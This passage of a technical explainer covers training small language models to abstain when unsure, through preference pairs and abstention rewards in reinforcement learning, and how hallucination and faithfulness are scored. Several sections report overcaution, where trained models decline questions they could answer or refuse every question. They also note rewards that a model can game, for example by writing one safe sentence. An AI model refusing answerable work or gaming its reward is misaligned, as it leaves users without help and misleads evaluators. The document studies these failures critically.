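Here p is the model's current probability of giving a reply, and p₀ is its probability of giving that reply before this stage of training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as p/p₀ for the better reply rises relative to p/p₀ for the worse one. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses β = 0.1 for a small model.

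The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, in the best model under this penalty, each reply's probability p is its starting probability p₀ times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β ln(p/p₀) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate model to predict rewards.

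Suppose fine-tuning on abstentions has made a model too cautious about answering questions on *Middlemarch*, but it still guesses the birthplace of the composer Germaine Tailleferre. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1.

| | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Where was Germaine Tailleferre born? |
| Better reply | George Eliot | I don't know |
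| Worse reply | I don't know | Lyon |
| Probability of better reply | 30% → 60% | 10% → 40% |
| Probability of worse reply | 60% → 30% | 40% → 10% |
| Value in square brackets | 0 → 1.39 | 0 → 2.77 |
| Loss | 0.693 → 0.626 | 0.693 → 0.564 |

"I don't know" is the worse reply in preference pairs where the model knows the answer, and the better reply in pairs where it doesn't. To reduce the loss on both kinds of pair, the model has to use whatever signs it has of whether it knows the answer.

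The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. For example, the loss would again be 0.626 if the correct answer, "George Eliot", fell from 30% to 15% and "I don't know" fell from 60% to 7.5%. A developer should therefore check accuracy on known questions as well as the loss.

### What pairs add to examples

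In supervised fine-tuning, an abstention example makes "I don't know" more likely for that question. Because many abstentions begin with the same few words, the effect can spread to questions the model could answer. Correct-answer examples counteract this only indirectly, because they never show an abstention as a mistake. A preference pair for a known question does this by marking the correct answer as preferred and the abstention as rejected.

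Preference pairs also handle borderline questions better than fine-tuning examples do. If phi-4 answered a question correctly three times in ten, the fine-tuning example had to be either the answer or an abstention, and the rules made it an abstention. The two pairs for the same question rank the correct answer first, the abstention second and the wrong answer last, the same order as in the net score.

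*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) compares fine-tuning on examples with direct preference optimization (DPO). It counts a reply as truthful if the model answers correctly or declines a question it doesn't know. The truthful rate was 66.9% with a prompt inviting the model to abstain, 74.8% after fine-tuning, and 77.9% after DPO. Fine-tuning had made the model decline some questions it knew, and preference optimization partly corrected this. The DPO model answered 39.3% of all questions correctly, out of a possible 45.1%, and properly declined 38.6%, out of a possible 55.0%. In another comparison, however, preference-trained models had a lower truthful rate than the fine-tuned one because they declined fewer unknown questions.

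DPO doesn't always teach small models to abstain. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to decline questions that an image couldn't answer. Both fine-tuning on examples and ORPO, a preference method like DPO, raised the refusal rate to between 84% and 95%. DPO reached 89% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but only 40% on the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 and 31% on the 8-billion-parameter version. False refusals on a set of harmless control questions did not increase, even after training on examples alone, so that training doesn't always make models refuse questions they should answer.

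### Refusals triggered by wording

A model may learn to abstain when it sees certain words rather than when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Moon's experiments, described earlier, showed that a line about abstaining can strongly affect a small model. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found the same effect when models were given documents. Small models instructed to refuse if the document was insufficient refused even when the document contained the answer, and without the instruction they almost always answered. The paper proposes preference pairs as a remedy. Phi-4 addresses the problem differently, using impossible questions worded like answerable ones.

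Stock abstention phrases can also be false. After R-Tuning, a model replied "It is not known" when asked where the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born, although the reference answer is Miami. It also said it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he died in Paris. These replies count as abstentions, but they state that nobody has the answer, and a user could easily believe them. The training replies should instead say that the model doesn't know.

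Training the model on refusals it generated itself may help. For safety refusals, the *Index SLM Technical Report* compares replies written by people with replies that the fine-tuned model generated when a system prompt instructed it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on its own refusals didn't have these effects. The same may apply to "I don't know" replies, but the experiment didn't test them.

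Another failure is to refuse and answer in the same reply. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, InternVL3 2B did this in 31% of its replies after fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B did it in 24% after DPO. Preference pairs that cover only the first five tokens, like phi-4's, don't directly train the model on what comes after a refusal, so developers who use them should check whole replies.

### Too many abstentions

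*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained with preference pairs to answer only from retrieved documents.

| | Trust-Align 3B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined, before → after training | 36% → 89% | 57% → 90% |
| Answerable questions attempted, after training | 44% | 43% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions, before → after training | 50% → 52% | 61% → 57% |

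Every other setup in the comparison attempted at least 79% of the answerable questions. The accuracy of these more cautious models on attempted questions barely changed, though it should have risen if the training had taught them to recognize which answers they would get right. Other models correctly answered many of the questions that these models declined. Part of the caution may be intentional, since they were trained not to answer from memory.

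In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used IBM's Granite 3.3 2B to compare two ways of choosing which examples get an "I don't know" reply. One followed R-Tuning and used the questions the model got wrong, while the other picked 30% of the questions at random. They then trained both resulting models with reinforcement learning.

On medical multiple-choice questions, R-Tuning labels and random labels had similar net scores, at +2 and −1. On mathematics problems, R-Tuning labels did much worse, scoring −12 compared with +9 for random labels. Jha and colleagues blame the mix of training examples, because the R-Tuning model answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with about 30% for the random version. They suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the examples when using R-Tuning labels, but haven't tested this. Their test sets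 had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

Random labels contain no information about which questions the model can answer. If they can match or beat R-Tuning labels, the number of abstentions in the training data may matter as much as which questions have them. Better labels could still help. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) selects examples using the model's internal beliefs, not just whether its answers are correct, to reduce both over-refusal and hallucination. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds preference pairs to counter the over-refusal that often follows training on refusal examples alone.

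### Labels that expire

Labels can go out of date during fine-tuning, just as a filter can during continued pretraining. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the MMLU questions it answered most correctly and confidently. Correctness scores rose on 69% of the questions that started below 0.5. The figure includes small improvements, so many of these questions may have stayed below 0.5.

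R-Tuning's results suggest how large the effect can be. On the familiar ParaRel topics, LLaMA 7B answered 38% of the test questions correctly before training and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. Labels based on the untrained model would mark many of the newly answerable questions as uncertain. The R-Tuning model attempted 44% of the questions, which is much closer to 38% than to 64%.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* proposes a trial round of fine-tuning before the developer builds the abstention data, to show which answers will improve. A simpler option is to sample the model again after supervised fine-tuning and use the new labels for the preference pairs. Phi-4's preference pairs instead used labels from the base model.

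Evaluations can have the same flaw. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines known and unknown questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly, so a question the model has since learned to answer still counts as one it should decline.

### Loss in later training

Training a model on something else can make it abstain much less often. In Jha and colleagues' medical test, the share of "I don't know" replies fell from about 60% after R-Tuning to 8% after reinforcement learning that slightly penalized abstaining. Becker and colleagues showed that this can happen even within one dataset, when the examples that don't teach abstention state facts the model doesn't know.

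The order in which a model is taught different kinds of refusal also affects how many questions it still answers correctly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models from three families to decline both unsafe requests and questions whose answers they didn't know. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced correct answers and general ability. Teaching knowledge refusals first preserved both, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

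Microsoft included some abstention data in every stage of phi-4's post-training, a small precaution that took up at most about 5% of the preference pairs. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model for a new task can do the same with questions relabeled for the current model, then repeat the closed-book tests on both known and unknown questions.

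## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning trains a model on new replies that it writes throughout training, while supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization usually use replies prepared in advance. The scores on these new replies show how often the model currently answers each question correctly, so the developer doesn't have to label questions as known or unknown. Whether the model learns to abstain depends mainly on how many points an abstention earns.

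### Why a right-or-wrong reward leads to guessing

A reward of one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else encourages guessing during training, just as the same scoring does on a benchmark. Lowering the zero to −1 does not change this incentive if abstentions and wrong answers still get the same score.

The usual remedy is to give abstentions their own reward, r. Suppose a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from giving it, so answering pays when

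p > (1 + r) / 2

| Reward for abstaining, r | Answering pays above | Equivalent benchmark penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 |

The last column gives the penalty for a wrong answer, (1 + r)/(1 − r), that would set the same threshold on a test where a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero. At r = 0, the reward matches the net score.

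### Eight replies to one question

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's replies to the same question with one another. Each reply gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much each step can change the model, and often adds a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

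Suppose a model answers "Where was Germaine Tailleferre born?" eight times. One reply correctly names Saint-Maur-des-Fossés, five name other places, and two are "I don't know". At r = 0, the rewards add up to −4, so the mean is −0.5. An abstention is 0.5 above the mean, and dividing that by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives it an advantage of about +0.71.

| Reply | Advantage, 1-or-0 reward | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
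|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | +2.65 | +2.50 | +2.12 | +1.68 |
| Wrong (5) | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Abstention (2) | −0.38 | +0.19 | +0.71 | +1.07 |

Training with a 1-or-0 reward discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. With r = 0, training encourages abstentions, though it still encourages correct answers most.

If the group had five correct answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the same reward would give the abstentions an advantage of −0.71. In general, an abstention gets a positive advantage when the share of correct answers among the group's attempts is below (1 + r)/2. This condition is the threshold formula with the model's current success rate in place of p. The success rate in the Tailleferre group is one in six (17%).

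Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes. The advantages at r = 0 would then be +1.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which have the same signs as with the division.

If all eight replies are wrong, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to abstain this way, however large r is.

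### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how a 1-or-0 reward affects abstention. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but in ordinary training that reply never earned a point.

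Before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterward, it declined 8%, and the other three models declined at most 1%. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar drop among reasoning models.

To counter this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The unanswerable version omits the starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture replied "I don't know."

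The reward was one point for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and zero otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
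| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The cost was higher on a set of 40 harder competition problems, where accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points.

Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and the answerable questions were all mathematics. A model that declined every factual question would therefore have scored 100% on them. Shi and colleagues' conclusion from the factual questions that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge is too strong.

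The right share of unanswerable problems varied between models. A 1% share had little effect. The 1.5B model did not learn to decline until the share reached 30%. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

The reward helps explain the last result. Suppose a model sees no sign of whether a problem is answerable, and a share u of the training problems are not. Declining earns u points on average. Answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Declining therefore pays when

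p < u / (1 − u)

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, declining gives a higher expected reward than answering when p is below 11%. The threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable and to 100% when half are, so in the last case the model should decline every problem unless there is evidence that the problem is answerable.

Mislabeled problems further encourage the model to decline. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems, only 87% met the criteria for being unanswerable. The reward also never favors declining an answerable question, so it can't directly teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it doesn't know.

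### Trying different abstention rewards

Jha and colleagues varied r while keeping the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
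|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The threshold formula accounts for much of this. At r = −0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 25%. Guessing among four options already gives a 25% chance, so a model has no reason to abstain, and neither model did.

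At r = 0.3, a model that declines every question earns 0.3 points per question. Without the "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% right, so answering everything would earn it −0.06 points per question. It would earn 0.63 if it could tell exactly which of its answers were right and declined the rest, but it learned to decline everything. Qwen3 4B got 67.5% right without the option, so answering everything would earn it 0.35 points per question, slightly more than declining everything.

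Qwen3 4B learned to choose which questions to answer. At r = 0.3, 82% of its attempts were correct, up from 71% before training. But the number of correct answers fell by about as much as the number of wrong ones, so its net score stayed at 38. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong medical answer is than no answer.

On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone didn't teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of the problems. If that rate applied to every problem, about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention. On MedMCQA, where the rate was 6.6%, about two in five groups would.

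Training at r = −0.25 raised Granite's mathematics accuracy from 46% to 66%, with no abstentions, for a net score of +32. Its net scores were much lower, at −12 and +9, when supervised fine-tuning taught it to abstain first, so getting better at the problems helped more than learning to decline them.

The same r had very different effects depending on the earlier fine-tuning. After R-Tuning, Granite abstained on 4–8% of the MedMCQA questions at every reward tested from −0.5 to 0.1. On mathematics, its abstention rate rose from 26% at r = −0.6 to 81% at r = −0.25 and 96% at r = 0. Every mathematics setting after R-Tuning had a negative net score, so abstaining on every question would have scored better. A developer can use the formula to choose a starting value for r, but has to test how the model behaves with it.

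### TruthRL

In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues got much better results from r = 0 with somewhat larger models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Two of those, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require combining several facts. They prompted the models to reason step by step and reply "I don't know" if uncertain.

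The table shows Llama's closed-book results, averaged over the four sets. (The paper uses "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, listed here as "wrong".)

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |
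| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| Abstention reward, r = 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | +10.5 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers but never abstained. With r = 0, the model abstained about as often as after R-Tuning but answered 11 more questions per hundred correctly. Per hundred questions, it gave 33 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and only one fewer correct answer. If it had declined the same number of extra questions at random, it would have lost about 13 correct answers.

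Qwen2.5 7B lost more correct answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. Both models still had slightly negative net scores on MuSiQue, the hardest set, so they answered too often there.

The method also worked on smaller models. The prompts for these CRAG results included retrieved web pages. The accuracy figures are calculated from the reported net scores and wrong answers.

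| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Net score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% → 49% | 45% → 22% | +2 → +27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% | 0 → +22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 57% | 44% → 19% | +5 → +37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% | +29 → +40 |

The smaller models gained more than the 32B model, partly because they started with more wrong answers to remove.

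Reinforcement learning on factual questions did not make Llama abstain too often on mathematics. On GSM8K, it got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. The R-Tuning version got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%, so it was also abstaining on problems it could solve.

Wei and colleagues also compared three abstention rewards for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
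|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | +30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | +37.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | +34.7 |

They conclude that r = 0 strikes the best balance, but the net score also gives abstentions zero points, so it favors that setting. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained at r = 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Even then, it would barely beat a model that refused every question, which would score 50.

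### What can go wrong with the score

A grader that rejects correct answers encourages a model to abstain too often. If the grader accepts only half of the correct answers, even a model that always answers correctly is marked right only 50% of the time, so at r = 0 it gains nothing by answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right.

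A more elaborate reward can also do worse. The researchers tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, with r = 0 on other questions. This lowered the average net score with retrieval from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed. *KARL* (2026) argues that fixed abstention rewards make models too cautious, and proposes a reward that adjusts as the model's knowledge changes during training.

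Training on the model's current replies seems to help. On the same average, direct preference optimization with fixed pairs had a net score of −10.1. Rebuilding the pairs after each round raised the score to +12.6 in the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. Reinforcement learning at r = 0 reached +25.6.

Adapting to the current replies doesn't always produce the right behavior on an individual question. In the Tailleferre group, r = 0 favors abstaining even though the group has a correct answer, so the model may stop trying to answer with a fact that it sometimes recalls. A developer who wants to preserve such facts could use a lower r. According to the paper, training penalizes abstention in any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer. Abstentions in these groups did become less common over training, but the Tailleferre group shows that the description doesn't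 hold for every group.

### Rewarding confidence or checked claims

Another approach is to have the model always answer but state how confident it is. RLCR, one of three such methods that Wei and colleagues describe, uses this reward:

reward = correct − (correct − s)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If a model has a 20% chance of being right and gives its confidence as 90%, its expected reward is −0.45. If it gives 20%, its expected reward is +0.04, the maximum. In general, the expected reward is highest when s equals p, the true probability of being right. That maximum is p², so the reward favors both accurate answers and stated confidence that matches the chance of being right.

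The other two methods, SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, also give the highest expected score when s equals p. But their formulas give the same reward to a wrong answer stated with zero confidence and a correct answer stated with full confidence. The formulas alone don't encourage correct answers, so the developer needs another way to preserve accuracy.

These methods address a weakness of small models, whose stated confidence is usually a poor guide to whether they are right. An app could also let users choose a confidence threshold and hide answers below it, without retraining the model. But if the app shows every answer, the user still sees an invented birthplace with a low confidence score beside it.

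Long replies need a different kind of grader, because they contain many claims and have no single reference answer. For short answers from memory, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train on TriviaQA converted into open-ended questions. For long replies, they use a reward that checks facts against long web texts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which the TruthRL paper cites, uses a binary reward based on retrieved documents.

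How the grader combines its judgments affects what the model writes. If each supported claim earns a point and each unsupported one loses a point, including a claim raises the expected reward when the claim is more than 50% likely to be supported. If the reward is the percentage of supported claims, the model can score well by writing one safe sentence, so a percentage reward needs a separate score for how much useful information the reply contains.

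### LFM2.5-8B-A1B

In May 2026, Liquid AI released LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model for laptops trained with an abstention reward. It has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster to run. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, the developers added a reinforcement learning stage to reduce hallucination. They used a varied set of knowledge questions and a reward based on avg@k (the share of k sampled answers that are correct). They wanted to teach the model to abstain beyond its reliable knowledge without losing what it knew.

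Liquid AI's post doesn't give the reward formula, so it is unclear whether the reward depends on avg@k measured before training, like the 256-attempt labels in TruthRL, or on the replies the model is currently producing. TruthRL's results suggest that using current replies would work better.

The company compared the new model with its predecessor, LFM2-8B-A1B, on AA-Omniscience.

| | LFM2-8B-A1B | LFM2.5-8B-A1B |
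|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.33% | 8.67% |
| Non-hallucination rate | 7.46% | 63.47% |
| Net score | −78.42 | −24.70 |

The share of wrong answers follows from the first two rows. The older model failed to answer 92.67% of the questions correctly and gave a false answer to 92.54% of those, or about 86% of all questions. The new model failed to answer 91.33% correctly and gave a false answer to 36.53% of those, or about 33% of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, the older model answered about 93 and got 7 right, while the new one answered about 42 and got almost 9 right.

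The new model gives far fewer false answers, but only about one in five of its answers is correct. If it answered only when it was more than 50% likely to be right, which is what the net score rewards, most of its answers would be correct. It would get a higher net score by declining every question.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Liquid AI also increased pretraining from 12 trillion to 38 trillion tokens, made the model reason before every answer, and added large-scale reinforcement learning for other skills. The post doesn't include results for the new model without the avg@k stage.

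Still, the extra pretraining probably explains little of the change in wrong answers, since accuracy rose by only 1.34 points. Reasoning is an unlikely explanation too. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports a net score of −83 for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, which reasons before answering, and −75 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, which doesn't. The company's account of the Thinking model's training mentions no abstention stage. The avg@k reward is therefore the most likely cause of most of the new abstentions, although only a controlled comparison could confirm it.

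### How it compares with other small models

Liquid AI tested several competing models for the same post. The shares of wrong and correct answers below are calculated from its reported scores, ignoring partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Share of given answers that are correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 7.3% | 85.8% | 8% | −78 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.7% | 33.4% | 21% | −25 |
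| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.1% | 58.8% | 12% | −51 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 17.2% | 68.7% | 20% | −52 |

Gemma 4 E4B answered about as many questions correctly as Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B but gave many more wrong answers. The comparison with Qwen3.5 4B is less favorable to LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Qwen's accuracy was 17.20%, twice that of Liquid AI's model, and its non-hallucination rate was only 16.99%. When the two models did give an answer, they were correct about equally often.

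If Qwen3.5 4B had randomly declined about half of the questions it answered, it would have gotten about 8% right and 34% wrong, for a net score of −25, the same as LFM2.5-8B-A1B's. LFM2.5-8B-A1B's lead in net score therefore comes from answering less often, not from more reliable answers. LFM2.5-8B-A1B knows less to begin with, so this doesn't mean that it abstains at random.

In August 2026, Liquid AI released a smaller model with a different training process, described in *LFM2.5-2.6B*. The company first trained separate specialist models, including one for knowledge and hallucination control, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This kept training for one skill from interfering with another, at least while the specialists were learning. The 2.6B model then wrote its own replies, and the specialist for each subject gave feedback on every token. A final round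 of reinforcement learning taught the model to use tools and complete longer tasks.

The post gives no reward formula for hallucination control either. No post from late June to mid-November 2026 listed on Liquid AI's *News and Updates* page has "hallucination" in its title.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* model card reports 8.13% accuracy, a non-hallucination rate of 59.04% and a net score of −29.50. The model therefore answered about 38% of all questions incorrectly, and about 18% of the answers it gave were correct. In the same test, Qwen3.5 4B had 17.63% accuracy and a non-hallucination rate of 12.66%, so about 20% of its answers were correct. If Qwen had declined questions at random until it answered as few as LFM2.5-2.6B, its net score would have been about −28, slightly better than LFM2.5-2.6B's.

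The model card labels these scores "AA-Omni-Public", which suggests they come from the 600 questions Artificial Analysis published. Artificial Analysis measured 12.8% accuracy for Qwen3.5 4B on the full set, so the company's scores are best compared only with one another. A one-point difference on 600 questions is six answers.

Liquid AI doesn't recommend LFM2.5-2.6B for knowledge-heavy tasks. The model card for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, reproduced in Unsloth's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, also advises against using that model for knowledge-intensive questions without retrieval.

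## Scoring faithfulness to a supplied document

A summary has no single right wording, so a grader has to compare it with the document instead of a reference answer.

### From claims to a score

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split the reply into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself.
2. Test each claim against the document, ignoring outside knowledge.
3. Combine the verdicts into a score for the reply, and average the scores over many replies.

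For the second step, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests several prompts for a language model acting as judge. One prompt requires the judge to label each sentence of the reply as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of evidence (a greeting, for example), and to quote the passage that supports or contradicts it.

Suppose a library posts a notice that it will close on March 3 for a new roof and reopen on April 14. Readers can return books to the town hall, and the library will waive fines for the period. A small model writes this summary:

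- The library will close on March 3 for a new roof.
- It will reopen on April 14.
- Readers can return books to the town hall, which will stay open late.
- The library will waive fines during the closure.

The notice doesn't mention the town hall's hours. The first and third sentences contain two claims each, so the summary has six claims, and one is unsupported.

| Unit scored | Supported | Score |
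|---|---|---|
| Claim | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Sentence | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Whole reply | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The claim score depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If it treats the first sentence as one claim, the score falls to 80%.

Reply-level scores also depend on how the errors are spread. If a hundred four-sentence summaries contain 24 unsupported sentences, 6% of all sentences are unsupported. But 24% of the summaries fail if each error is in a different summary, and only 6% fail if the errors fill six summaries completely. Longer replies are also more likely to fail. When each sentence has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, 8% of four-sentence replies fail, compared with 18% of ten-sentence replies.

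### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that builds systems for answering questions from documents, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. Each model summarizes a set of articles using only the text provided. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 fails as a whole. The "hallucination rate" Vectara reports is the share of summaries that fail. It isn't comparable with the closed-book hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers.

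The original test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories. In late 2025, Vectara replaced them with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual's account of how a processor starts up. The new prompt also limits a summary to 20% of the article's length.

Some models did much worse on the new test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b failed on 2.4% of the old documents but on more than 10% of the new ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only went from 2.9% to 3.3%. Changes to the prompt and the detector may also have contributed. The old scores used HHEM-2.1, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists the version in use in May 2026 as HHEM-2.3, which is closed, like the new document set.

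As of August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives scores for many small models on the old documents. The same models would probably fail more often on the new ones.

| Model | Summaries that failed | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.7% | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% | 86 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7% | 64 |
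| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.7% | 65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.8% | 110 |

Model size matters less here than in closed-book tests because the prompt contains the facts. Which generation a model belongs to seems to matter a great deal. Qwen2.5 1.5B failed on 15.8% of the documents, while Qwen3 1.7B failed on 4.4%.

These results don't show that Qwen3 0.6B is more faithful than Claude Opus 4, because Claude's summaries were much longer and had more room for errors. If errors occur at a constant rate per word, Claude would have failed about 2.9% of the time at Qwen's length, compared with Qwen's 3.7%. The gap between their measured rates is also small for a test of this size. Vectara scored only the 831 documents that every model had summarized, so a rate near 4% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With 7,700 articles, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

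### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests more kinds of requests than summarization. Jacovi and colleagues had people write 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. They published 860 of the prompts and kept the rest private. A reply counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support.

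Several language models judge each reply, because a single judge may favor its own outputs. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts for version 2 but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The score is the average of the judges' results.

The judges also disqualify replies that don't address the request. For example, suppose the request is to summarize the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply says that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the reply counts as inaccurate because it gives no reasons. In the first version, all three judges had to agree to disqualify a reply. Disqualifying replies lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to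 second.

On version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and GPT-5 mini 58.3%. Cheng and colleagues evaluated only commercial models, so there is no direct comparison here for a small open model. A developer could run a small model on the 860 public prompts, but would need to use the same judges.

### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared their new judges with human ratings of 320 replies. Based on their percentages, people found 252 of the replies fully grounded in the document and 68 not.

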